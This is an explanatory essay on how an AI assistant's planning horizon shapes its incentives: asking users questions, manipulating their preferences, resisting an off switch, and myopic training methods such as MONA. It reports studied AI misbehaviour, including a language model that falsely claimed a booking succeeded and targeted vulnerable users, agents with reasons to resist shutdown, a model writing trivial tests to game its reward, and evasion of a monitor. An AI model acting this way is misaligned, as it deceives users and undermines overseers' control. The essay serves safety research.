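The first choice is how much of the future to simulate. CollabLLM simulates up to six turns for each candidate reply, two in each of three continuations. Looking ahead over ten tasks of five turns each would take 150 turns across three continuations. Simulating only the current conversation and adding an estimate of what the assistant's knowledge will be worth afterwards takes less computation. With nine tasks still to come, knowing the two-style user's preference adds 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Asking then scores 2.7 in total, after a penalty of 1 for the question, and guessing scores 0.7. A full simulation of all ten tasks would give the same difference of 2. The estimate has to reflect how long users stay and how often the assistant will apply what it knows.

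Simulated users also need to resemble real ones in ways that affect how useful it is to ask them questions. Wu and colleagues' simulated users could consult a finished article or a correct solution, whereas real people are often still deciding what they want. Testing with a different simulator is useful but not sufficient. When Sun and colleagues tested their model with four other language models in the user's role, its accuracy stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but it still asked real programmers more demanding questions than the training had aimed for. For training across sessions, the simulated person should keep the same tastes while the tasks change. If the tasks repeat, as in LaMer, the assistant can succeed by remembering a solution without learning anything about the person.

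The penalty for asking a question should reflect the burden on real users, and trainers should check the penalty their reward formula actually applies. In CollabLLM's coding and maths training, each token adds 0.0005 to the penalty, so a question and answer totalling 100 tokens add 0.05. But the penalty is capped at 1, which a conversation reaches after 2,000 tokens. Even after training, the model wrote an average of 2,370 tokens per maths conversation, so another question probably added no penalty late in many of them.

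Finally, the assistant should train with the memory it will have when deployed, and it has to learn what to store there. A note about a user's preference doesn't help with the task that has just ended, so training on separate episodes gives the assistant no reason to write a good one. LaMer addresses this by rewarding each reflection according to how well the next attempt goes. If training includes successive tasks for the same person, an assistant could likewise be rewarded for a note when it improves the next task.

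## Checking whether a long horizon rewards changing what people want

Later tasks can make it worthwhile for an assistant to learn what a person wants. They can also make it worthwhile to change what the person wants, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

One change to the two-style example shows this. A user who wants style A still gives a good draft 1, but a user who wants style B now gives a good draft only 0.8, perhaps because the assistant is worse at long, formal writing. An assistant that knows the preference now earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 per task, which is 0.24 more than it earns by always writing in A. A question that lowers the assistant's total by 1 is therefore worth asking when the answer will inform more than 1/0.24, or about 4.2, tasks.

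Suppose the user answers "B". The assistant can write in B for a reward of 0.8 per task, or talk the user into preferring A for a reward of 1 per task. Persuasion adds 0.2 per task, so with a one-time penalty of 1 it increases total reward only over more than 5 tasks. Halving the penalty to 0.5 lowers that threshold to 2.5 tasks.

If persuading a user reduces the assistant's reward by 1, the assistant asks but doesn't persuade when its horizon is between 4.2 and 5 tasks. If the reduction is 3, that range extends from 4.2 to 15, and if it is 0.5, no such horizon exists. A designer rarely knows how easy users are to persuade, and some are much easier than others. So no horizon can be relied on to make learning a preference worthwhile without also making it worthwhile to change one.

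The assistant might push every user toward A without asking first. If the push works, the assistant gets a reward of 1 per task instead of 0.7. If pushing subtracts 1 from its total reward, it gives a net gain once the horizon exceeds 3.3 tasks, a shorter horizon than asking needs. The incentive to push would remain even if B users also gave good drafts a reward of 1. Asking and pushing would then both lead to 1 per task, and the assistant would choose whichever subtracted less from its total.

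### How the horizon affects the incentive

In the assistance games described so far, the assistant can't change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The same outcome can then get two scores, one based on what the person wanted before the change and one based on what they want after it, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use.

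In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further piece +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so influencing him produces a positive total only from the third step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible preferences and can't change back after switching. Every optimal policy makes the person switch if the horizon is long enough and the best average reward after the switch, as the changed person rates it, is higher than the best average without it. The B user meets the reward condition, since the best average is 1 after the switch and 0.8 without it.

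A longer horizon also allows influence that takes many steps, but it can discourage influence that does harm later. A recommender that optimizes only for the current click will show clickbait. One with a longer horizon can account for users losing trust and clicking less, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon, which has been studied as a remedy, therefore removes slow persuasion but not influence that is rewarded immediately.

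### When an assistant can bias what it learns

An assistant can also bias its own learning without changing the person. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can affect, on average, which reward function it learns.

The test is a small grid in which a child chooses a career. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 if the right goal is to become a banker, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if the right goal is to become a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The child learns the right goal by asking a parent. Until it asks, its objective gives the two careers equal weight.

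In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". It can earn only about 1 if it asks, while taking the money without asking counts as 4.9 under its mixed objective, so it never asks. By the parents' standard, it scores −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

A longer planning horizon doesn't fix this. Suppose a writing assistant's objective stays at 70% A and 30% B until the user states a preference, and users who prefer B rate good drafts only 0.6. An assistant that is sure the user would say "B" scores 0.7 per task by not asking and 0.6 by asking, so it gains more from not asking the longer it expects to work.

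In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the agent knows this too. It walks to the mother to get the answer it wants, although going straight to the money would earn more.

Removing the bias on average isn't enough either. When each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the agent asks the father because he is closer. If only the mother's answer counts, the agent earns 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent that walks to her. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend learning processes that depend only on facts outside the agent's control, such as what the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For a writing assistant, the equivalent might be what the user would have wanted if they hadn't used it. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly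 be riggable, and people often change their instructions to assistants.

### Changing who the users are

An assistant can also raise its average rating by losing the users it serves badly. If every B user in the modified example leaves, the average rises from 0.94 to 1, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender. Showing an article makes a reader more interested in its topic, and readers use the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained 20 recommenders at once and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. With this loop, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster.

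The outer loop increased these changes only for recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, it slightly reduced them. A weak model may therefore pass a test for this problem that a stronger one would fail.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it can't benefit from changes it has made. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news recommender.

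### Evidence from recommenders

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared horizons more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever those users expect the recommender to serve well. Some tastes led to more predictable choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users toward those tastes.

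The table shows how the same recommendations score under users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A myopic recommender here considers only the current list of items. The penalized versions were trained to score well on all three measures.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
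|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement and did worst on the other two measures. The myopic one moved users in the same direction, but less. But with the penalty, the long-term version stayed closer to users' original tastes than the myopic one did. A long horizon can help an agent avoid changing people if its objective counts the change as a loss.

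Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The simulation therefore shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) found similar behavior with Q-learning, also in simulation.

### Evidence from language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn to manipulate people even when training covers only one or two turns. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts.

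In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried it. The influence led to higher ratings within two turns, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic.

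The model could also single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to give it to those users and behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but discouraged users from booking instead.

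Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. Training at those lengths was unstable, so this is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

Later studies used real users instead of simulated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models to earn positive reactions and tested them on a live service. Positive feedback rose significantly, but the method also gave models ways to game the reward, a risk already seen in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) warns that companies usually collect preferences in single interactions, when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing.

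There is also evidence that using an AI changes what people want next. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

None of these studies shows that a longer horizon makes a language model more manipulative. That claim rests on the theory and the recommender simulations. The evidence that short horizons don't prevent manipulation is stronger.

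### Losing the reason to defer

A patient assistant that learns a preference early may also stop accepting correction early. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth 1 if it suits the person and −1 if it doesn't, and the robot is 70% sure that it does. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. If the person always decides correctly, announcing the plan is worth 0.7, because the person will stop a bad one, so the robot gains 0.3 by deferring. At 99% certainty it gains only 0.01, and at 100% it gains nothing.

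Deferring can do harm if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot is confident to degree p, announcing is worth p − e and acting is worth 2p − 1. The robot should therefore defer only when

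$$p < 1 - e.$$

With a person who is wrong one time in twenty, it stops deferring once it is more than 95% sure.

The horizon affects how soon this happens. In the original two-style example, an assistant that expects three tasks never asks, so it stays 70% sure and always gains by letting the user veto a draft. One that expects two hundred tasks asks at the start. If it takes the answer as certain, it has nothing to gain from a veto after that, and if the user misread the question, it will then treat every correction as a mistake.

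An assistant that allows for changing preferences grows less sure of what a user wants as time passes since the user's last answer. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance before each new task that the preference is redrawn at the original odds. After the user answers "A", it is 97% sure of A one task later and 94% sure after two, so it starts deferring to that user again.

This works only if the assistant's uncertainty covers the actual error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, an error the system doesn't account for. In half of those cases it takes an action that loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the 2 it can gain at most. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty reward function makes obeying look like a mistake. Programming the system to obey raises the average to 0.9,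 but the problem returns if the system can avoid situations where the person can press the switch. Carey adds that a bad discount rate can cause related problems, so a wrongly chosen horizon is one of the errors people might need the switch for.

LessWrong's *updated deference* describes a further difficulty, the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure of its goal might accept shutdown because people know more about that goal. But it could do better by its own standard if it avoided shutdown, learned what people know and then acted alone. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised the same possibility.

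The AI's reason to resist grows with the planning horizon. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 per task after learning what people want, expects people to achieve 0.9 per task without it, and would incur a one-time loss of 2 by resisting. Resisting would then gain 0.1 per task, which outweighs the loss if more than 20 tasks remain.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its starting beliefs had ruled out the right one. He added that a goal 0.1% away from the right one would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which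 can happen well before it is certain. He also thought that any learning rule anyone can now state would leave the AI's goal far from what people value.

Yudkowsky's first point follows from the value of information, and it applies to ordinary assistants too. His second is much harder to test. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way the AI can't correct.

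Other work questions how far uncertainty makes an AI defer to people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants can serve them better than one that follows every order. They suggest a middle ground that errs toward obedience.

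*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes it as a strict ranking of goals that doesn't require the assistant to be uncertain about people's preferences. If accepting correction ranks above the task, no number of later tasks can outweigh it.

### Checks a designer can run

A designer can first check whether the assistant's objective uses the person's initial, current or final preferences. The table shows three ways to treat a user over ten tasks. The user starts out wanting B, the assistant knows what the user wants, and persuasion carries a penalty of 0.5.

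| What the assistant does | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes in B throughout | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Persuades the user first, then writes in A | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Writes in A and persuades the user on the last task | −0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Judging an assistant by the user's final preferences is especially risky because one late change in them can make all the earlier work look good. Even an assistant that looks only one task ahead would persuade the user at the end. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models, in which people judge replies afterwards, resembles judging by final preferences. Recommenders that learn from clicks use current preferences. Training for a long time on a reward model learned once is closer to using initial preferences.

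Using the user's initial preferences avoids the incentive here, but it ties the assistant to what the user used to want. If the user comes to prefer A on their own, the assistant will keep writing in B or even try to change the user back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations in which stronger anchoring to past preferences left people worse off, though faster updating could offset some of the harm. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious, sometimes recommending that the AI do nothing.

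The next check is to train the same assistant at several horizons and measure whether users' preferences drift more at the longer ones. Preferences change anyway, so the designer needs a baseline, such as a group that uses a version with no long-term training. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on the total drift from such a baseline and on the drift in any single step.

The measurement can go wrong in several ways:

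- Users' requests are not independent evidence of what they want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so it is better to ask about preferences outside the conversation.
- An average can hide a vulnerable minority, like the 2% in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and it can improve because dissatisfied users have left. The designer should follow the same people over time and include those who stop using the assistant.
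- A simulated user can make drift look smaller than it is. When Carroll and colleagues used a learned model of users to evaluate their long-term recommender, its score by initial preferences came out as 1.28, but the true figure was −0.08.
- Long-horizon training may simply fail, so the designer should confirm that it raised long-term reward before treating a lack of drift as reassuring.

If drift rises with the horizon, the objective probably rewards slow influence, and the designer should change the objective or shorten the horizon. If drift is high at every horizon, the feedback itself probably rewards influence, and a shorter horizon won't fix it. If drift falls as the horizon grows, the short-horizon assistant may, like the clickbait recommender, be gaining ratings now from changes users will later regret.

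## Limiting the horizon as a safety measure

If a long horizon can reward an assistant for changing what people want, one response is to have the assistant count only the reward of its current step. It then gains nothing by arranging for higher rewards later, so it has no reason to win a user's trust today in order to exploit it next week, or to disable a monitor that would lower its score tomorrow.

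Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe the most serious danger that limiting the horizon is meant to remove. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward, which gives it an incentive to gain power and then interfere with how it gets that reward. Gaining power usually takes time and brings reward late, so a myopic agent has little reason to seek it.

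Asking a question also takes time and pays off late. Most proposals for myopic agents therefore include some other source of foresight.

### Approval in place of a horizon

Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014, an idea that Farquhar and colleagues later built on. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A chess program built this way plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the winning moves.

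The agent's choices are therefore limited by what the overseer can recognize as good, but Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless agent, but not one that pursues the wrong goal with all its ability. The overseer can also approve of the agent asking her what she wants, which gives it a way to find out when it is unsure.

*Open Problems in Myopia*, which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, explores what a myopic agent would be like by considering one that imitates a person and gives no weight to later steps. A perfect imitation of someone who acts safely is also safe, but according to the paper, an imperfect one would not be. Myopia matters here because an agent that gave weight to later steps might imitate badly now to make its later work easier, for instance by steering a conversation toward subjects on which the person is predictable.

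Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* treats myopia as one way an agent can consider some effects of its choices and ignore others. Players in a Nash equilibrium do this when each chooses the best strategy given what the others are doing. A player's strategy also affects its payoff indirectly, because the other players know the strategy, but the player ignores this effect. Similarly, a myopic assistant could know that asking a question will improve next week's report and still give that no weight.

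### Letting a person do the exploring

The boxed agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* counts reward only until its human operator leaves the room, yet it keeps learning from one episode to the next. It can do this because a second person, the mentor, explores for it. In some episodes the mentor chooses all the actions, and the agent watches what happens. The agent never has to give up reward for knowledge, because a separate formula decides when the mentor takes over:

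$$p = \min\{1,\; \eta \times \text{IG}\}.$$

Here p is the probability that the mentor handles the next episode, IG is how much the agent expects to learn from that episode about the world and how the mentor acts, and η is a number the designer sets.

The mentor handles episodes less and less often. Each episode brings, on average, at least p × IG of information, which equals p²/η when p is below 1. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the expected sum of p² over all episodes must be finite. If that sum is C, the mentor handles at most √(CN) of the first N episodes on average. With C = 4, that is 20 of the first 100 and 200 of the first 10,000. The paper also proves that the agent's reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn.

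These results apply to an idealized agent that has to consider a set of possible worlds large enough to include the real one, which no computer could do. C could be enormous for such an agent. The safety result also depends on a further assumption and holds only in the long run.

The formula also ignores how useful the information is. Suppose the two-style user's preference is the only thing the agent doesn't know, and the mentor would begin by asking about it. The answer provides 0.88 bits of information, so with η = 1 the mentor takes over the first episode with probability 0.88. That probability is the same whether the user has one task left or two hundred, and whether the question costs 0.1 or 10. A designer using this method for an assistant would have to account for deployment length and the cost of asking when setting η. And if the mentor never asks about style, the agent won't get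 the answer, however often the mentor takes over.

### Objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, argued in 2020 that myopic training gives up a lot of ability for no clear gain in safety. In ordinary training, a supervisor only has to recognize a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it. A program that checks who won is enough to train AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best Go players. Myopic training would have required someone to judge how much each move helped, and Ngo thought this would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

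Defenders replied that if an action's effects take decades to appear, someone has to predict them anyway, and they would rather a person did it than the agent. They also hoped to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge.

Ngo also pointed out that any approvals can be turned into ordinary rewards that make the same behavior optimal. If M(s,a) is the approval for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, the equivalent reward is

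$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

Suppose the two-style user has ten tasks and γ is 1. A perfect overseer assigns an approval of 9 to asking, which is the total the assistant can expect if it asks now. Once the assistant knows the answer, its best action has an approval of 10. The equivalent reward for asking is 9 − 10 = −1, the same as the original penalty. Perfect approvals therefore give the assistant the same incentives as the original reward, including any incentive to do harm.

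Defenders accepted the equation but thought that people's mistakes in approvals are less dangerous than their mistakes in rewards. A small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available, while a small mistake in an approval is more likely to make one bad action look good. For example, a program trained to race a boat went around in circles because the circles earned points, but a person judging each action would have disapproved of them.

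Ngo answered that these mistakes are not independent if the overseer judges every action by where she thinks it leads. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to forecast the rest. If her forecast is detailed enough to show whether the novel will be good, it may also be detailed enough for the propaganda to influence her. A forecast too vague to influence her is probably also too vague to train a capable novelist.

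This objection seems strong when success depends on the details of a long plan, but weaker for questions about preferences. To judge whether a question about style is worth asking, the overseer needs to know roughly how many tasks the answer will inform and how much it will improve them, but she doesn't have to imagine the drafts.

Both sides agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking. An agent that earns approval for far-sighted actions may do best by reasoning about distant consequences, just as it would with ordinary rewards. Carlsmith thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care about what happens after the episode, even if the episodes are short. Approving far-sighted actions arguably trains models in this way.

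### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It targets reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designer wouldn't want. MONA addresses hacks that need at least two steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

An ordinary agent is trained to maximize its current reward plus the discounted rewards of all later steps. A MONA agent is trained to choose

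$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right],$$

where r^I is the immediate reward for the action and r^A is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. She makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. To train a neural network this way, the program cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then updates the network as usual.

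Farquhar and colleagues prove which things an ordinary agent and a MONA agent have an incentive to control. In their diagram, an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that action. For an ordinary agent, every later reward counts, and the path from its action runs through all later states, so it has an incentive to control all those states. For a MONA agent, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so it has an incentive to control those two and the current state, but no later state or reward.

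The theorem leaves the agent with one important incentive, which is to make the overseer think that an action will turn out well when it won't.

### The test-writing experiment

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length.

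Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step, writing the tests, with the program's score, so the model could gain by making the tests easy to pass.

After about 500 training steps, the model given ordinary training answered a problem about sorting a list by writing the same test ten times, always with a list that was already in order. Its program then returned whatever list it received. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests, but much lower scores on a separate set of good tests.

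Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at programming problems to show improvement. They think the instruction may have subtly affected what it learned. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to hacking, but the model learned nothing new with MONA.

In a second experiment, a model assessed loan applications under a monitor. With ordinary training, it learned to let applicants' nationality affect its decisions despite the monitor, but with MONA it did not.

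### Longer horizons in the camera gridworld

The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent moves around a small grid and earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn at most 1. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and earn 2.

Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves, so moving can subtract at most 0.5. The second box is worth 1, so hacking increases the total reward even if it requires the longest detour that fits in the episode. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore always block the camera if it has time.

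The overseer's approval was based on how valuable each position would be to an agent that pushed in one box and stopped. Farquhar and colleagues then let the agent optimize over anything from one step to the whole episode. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent did the job as intended. As the horizon grew, there were more starting positions from which it blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking.

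In a version where the agent had to place up to three boxes to block the camera, hacking took more work, and the agent began to hack only at a longer planning horizon. A designer can't rely on hacking being that hard, though, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the easiest hack will take.

A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less effective. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the best-looking two-step route ends badly. A myopic agent could also carry out the first part of a hack by accident, because that part looks good in itself. The researchers think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which seems right. But they can still happen, so the method reduces the risk without eliminating it.

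In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned approval by training one classifier to predict the intended behavior and another to predict hacking, then using the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The table compares the best result with figures from the original release.

| | Hacked the camera | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
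| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent trained with learned approval did not hack, but it was nearly useless. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is little evidence of safety. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the results come from a single run. With more training, the agent might have learned the job or learned to hack.

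### What MONA can't do

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the test-writing task, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned a stored answer. Flattery also takes only one step, so MONA would probably not have prevented the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgment.

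Limiting the horizon can also make agents less capable. One of AlphaGo's best moves against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players. An overseer would have disapproved of that move, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it. A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer, because she may recognize a good action that she wouldn't have thought of.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised more monitoring first, since people could still detect and correct most hacks. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. Models have become far more capable since then, so that advice may be out of date.

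### The cost for learning preferences

An assistant scored one turn at a time never asks the two-style user a question, because asking scores −1 and a draft in style A scores 0.7 on average.

Suppose the overseer expects the answer to a question to improve ten tasks by 0.3 each, for a total of 3. If she adds that forecast to the score for asking, the score rises from -1 to 2 and the assistant asks. The assistant still counts only the current turn, but it will ask questions as if it had whatever planning horizon she used in her forecast.

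Her forecast has to include the draft that the question postpones. With four tasks left, asking is worthwhile by the original calculation, because it gains 1.2 and loses 1. If she adds only the 1.2 to the question's approval, the question scores 0.2 and a draft scores 0.7, so the assistant guesses. It would ask only with at least six tasks left. Adding another 0.7 for the postponed draft restores the correct threshold of four.

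A more general solution is to forecast the total reward that will follow each action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if this forecast is accurate and assumes the overseer takes over after the action, a MONA agent does at least as well as she would. Suppose she would never think of asking, but would use an answer if she had one. With ten tasks left, she forecasts a total of 9 if the assistant asks and 7 if it doesn't, so it asks. If she would instead ignore the answer and keep writing in A, the forecast for asking falls to 6, and the assistant guesses.

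A MONA assistant won't learn to ask questions whose use its overseer can't foresee. An assistant with its own long horizon might discover that asking new users who will read their documents prevents many corrections months later, even if nobody could have said why. A MONA assistant would miss this if its overseer saw no use for the question and so didn't approve of it.

Smaller errors in her forecast matter too. If she expects the answer to help with two tasks when it would help with ten, the assistant guesses and the user loses 2 on average. If she expects ten tasks and only one follows, the assistant asks and the user loses 0.7.

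An overseer can also undervalue questions because she already knows the answer. Christiano described a similar problem with an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent drives across, because that is very probably the best action.

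A user who rates her own assistant is in the same position. She knows she wants style B, so a draft in B seems best to her and a question seems like a waste of time. If she gives 1 to a draft in the right style and 0 to anything else, the assistant expects 0.7 from writing in A and 0 from asking. She has to judge each action by what the assistant knew when it chose, so the assistant probably has to show her its uncertainty.

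One clear advantage of approval over a long horizon is that an overseer can give credit for the later benefits of asking a question but not for those of talking a user into a preference that is easier to satisfy. A discount factor applies equally to both kinds of benefit.

### When approval comes from simulated outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test replacing an overseer's forecasts, which take effort to produce, with a simulation. They scored the first step by having a frozen copy of a model, which was no longer learning, finish the task and then scoring its decision. Hacking came back even though the model in training was still myopic, because that model learned to write the first step in a way that influenced the frozen model's decision.

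This seems to conflict with the results on asking questions, because CollabLLM, which taught a model to ask by simulating the next turns of the conversation, depends on the same kind of score. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves of actions that would help her.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
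3. She relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulation and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and she uses the result.
6. She waits for the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary training.

The frozen model in the loan task stood in for the overseer, as in the fourth method. CollabLLM is closer to the fifth method, because the model being trained continues the conversation with a simulated user. By this ranking, CollabLLM should be more vulnerable to hacking than the method that failed.

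The most important similarity between the two cases is that a reply earns credit for whatever raises the simulated score, even if no one can see why. This could teach an assistant to ask leading questions. Suppose users who want style B rate good drafts only 0.8, as in the earlier example, and the simulated user is easily persuaded. An honest question leads to an average of 0.94 per task, while a leading question such as "I'd suggest something short and plain, is that all right?" leads to 1 if the user always agrees. Over ten tasks the leading question scores 10 and the honest one 9.4, so training favors the leading one, though an overseer who read both could tell them apart.

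The loan experiment and CollabLLM differ in how far the final score departs from what the designer wants. Farquhar and colleagues built the loan data so that the unwanted behavior would score higher, whereas CollabLLM mainly rewarded things that users do want, such as a document close to the one they had in mind. If the score were exactly right, there would be nothing to hack. But CollabLLM's score also included a language model's rating of the conversation, which is much easier to exploit.

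A short simulation also limits the damage. CollabLLM simulated only two turns ahead, so a hack that took longer would have received no reward. A designer who lengthens the simulation to reward questions that help later will also reward slower hacks. A simulation also can't teach a model to exploit weaknesses that only real users have, but it can teach the model to exploit the simulated user's weaknesses, some of which real users may share.

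The loan result is a good reason to look for leading questions and similar tricks in assistants trained by simulation, but it doesn't show that such training usually produces them, because it comes from one task designed to create an incentive to hack.

A designer could also use simulations to estimate in advance how much it helps, on average, to know a user's preferred style. The overseer would then give that fixed score to any honest question about style. Because the score doesn't depend on what happens after a particular question, the assistant gains nothing by wording the question to influence the answer. It could still gain by making a leading question look honest, but that is a single-step hack, which the overseer has a better chance of catching. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on an assistant.

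### Comparing the options

The table applies each approach to a two-style user who brings ten tasks in ten separate conversations. It assumes that the assistant remembers the answer, that forecasts are accurate, and that each question carries a penalty of 1, whoever asks it.

| Approach | Who decides whether later tasks justify a question | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic by turn, no approval | Nobody | 7 |
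| Myopic by turn, with approval | The overseer | 9 |
| Horizon of one conversation | Nobody | 7 |
| People do the exploring | Whoever chooses the questions | 9 |
| Full horizon with monitoring | The assistant | 9 |

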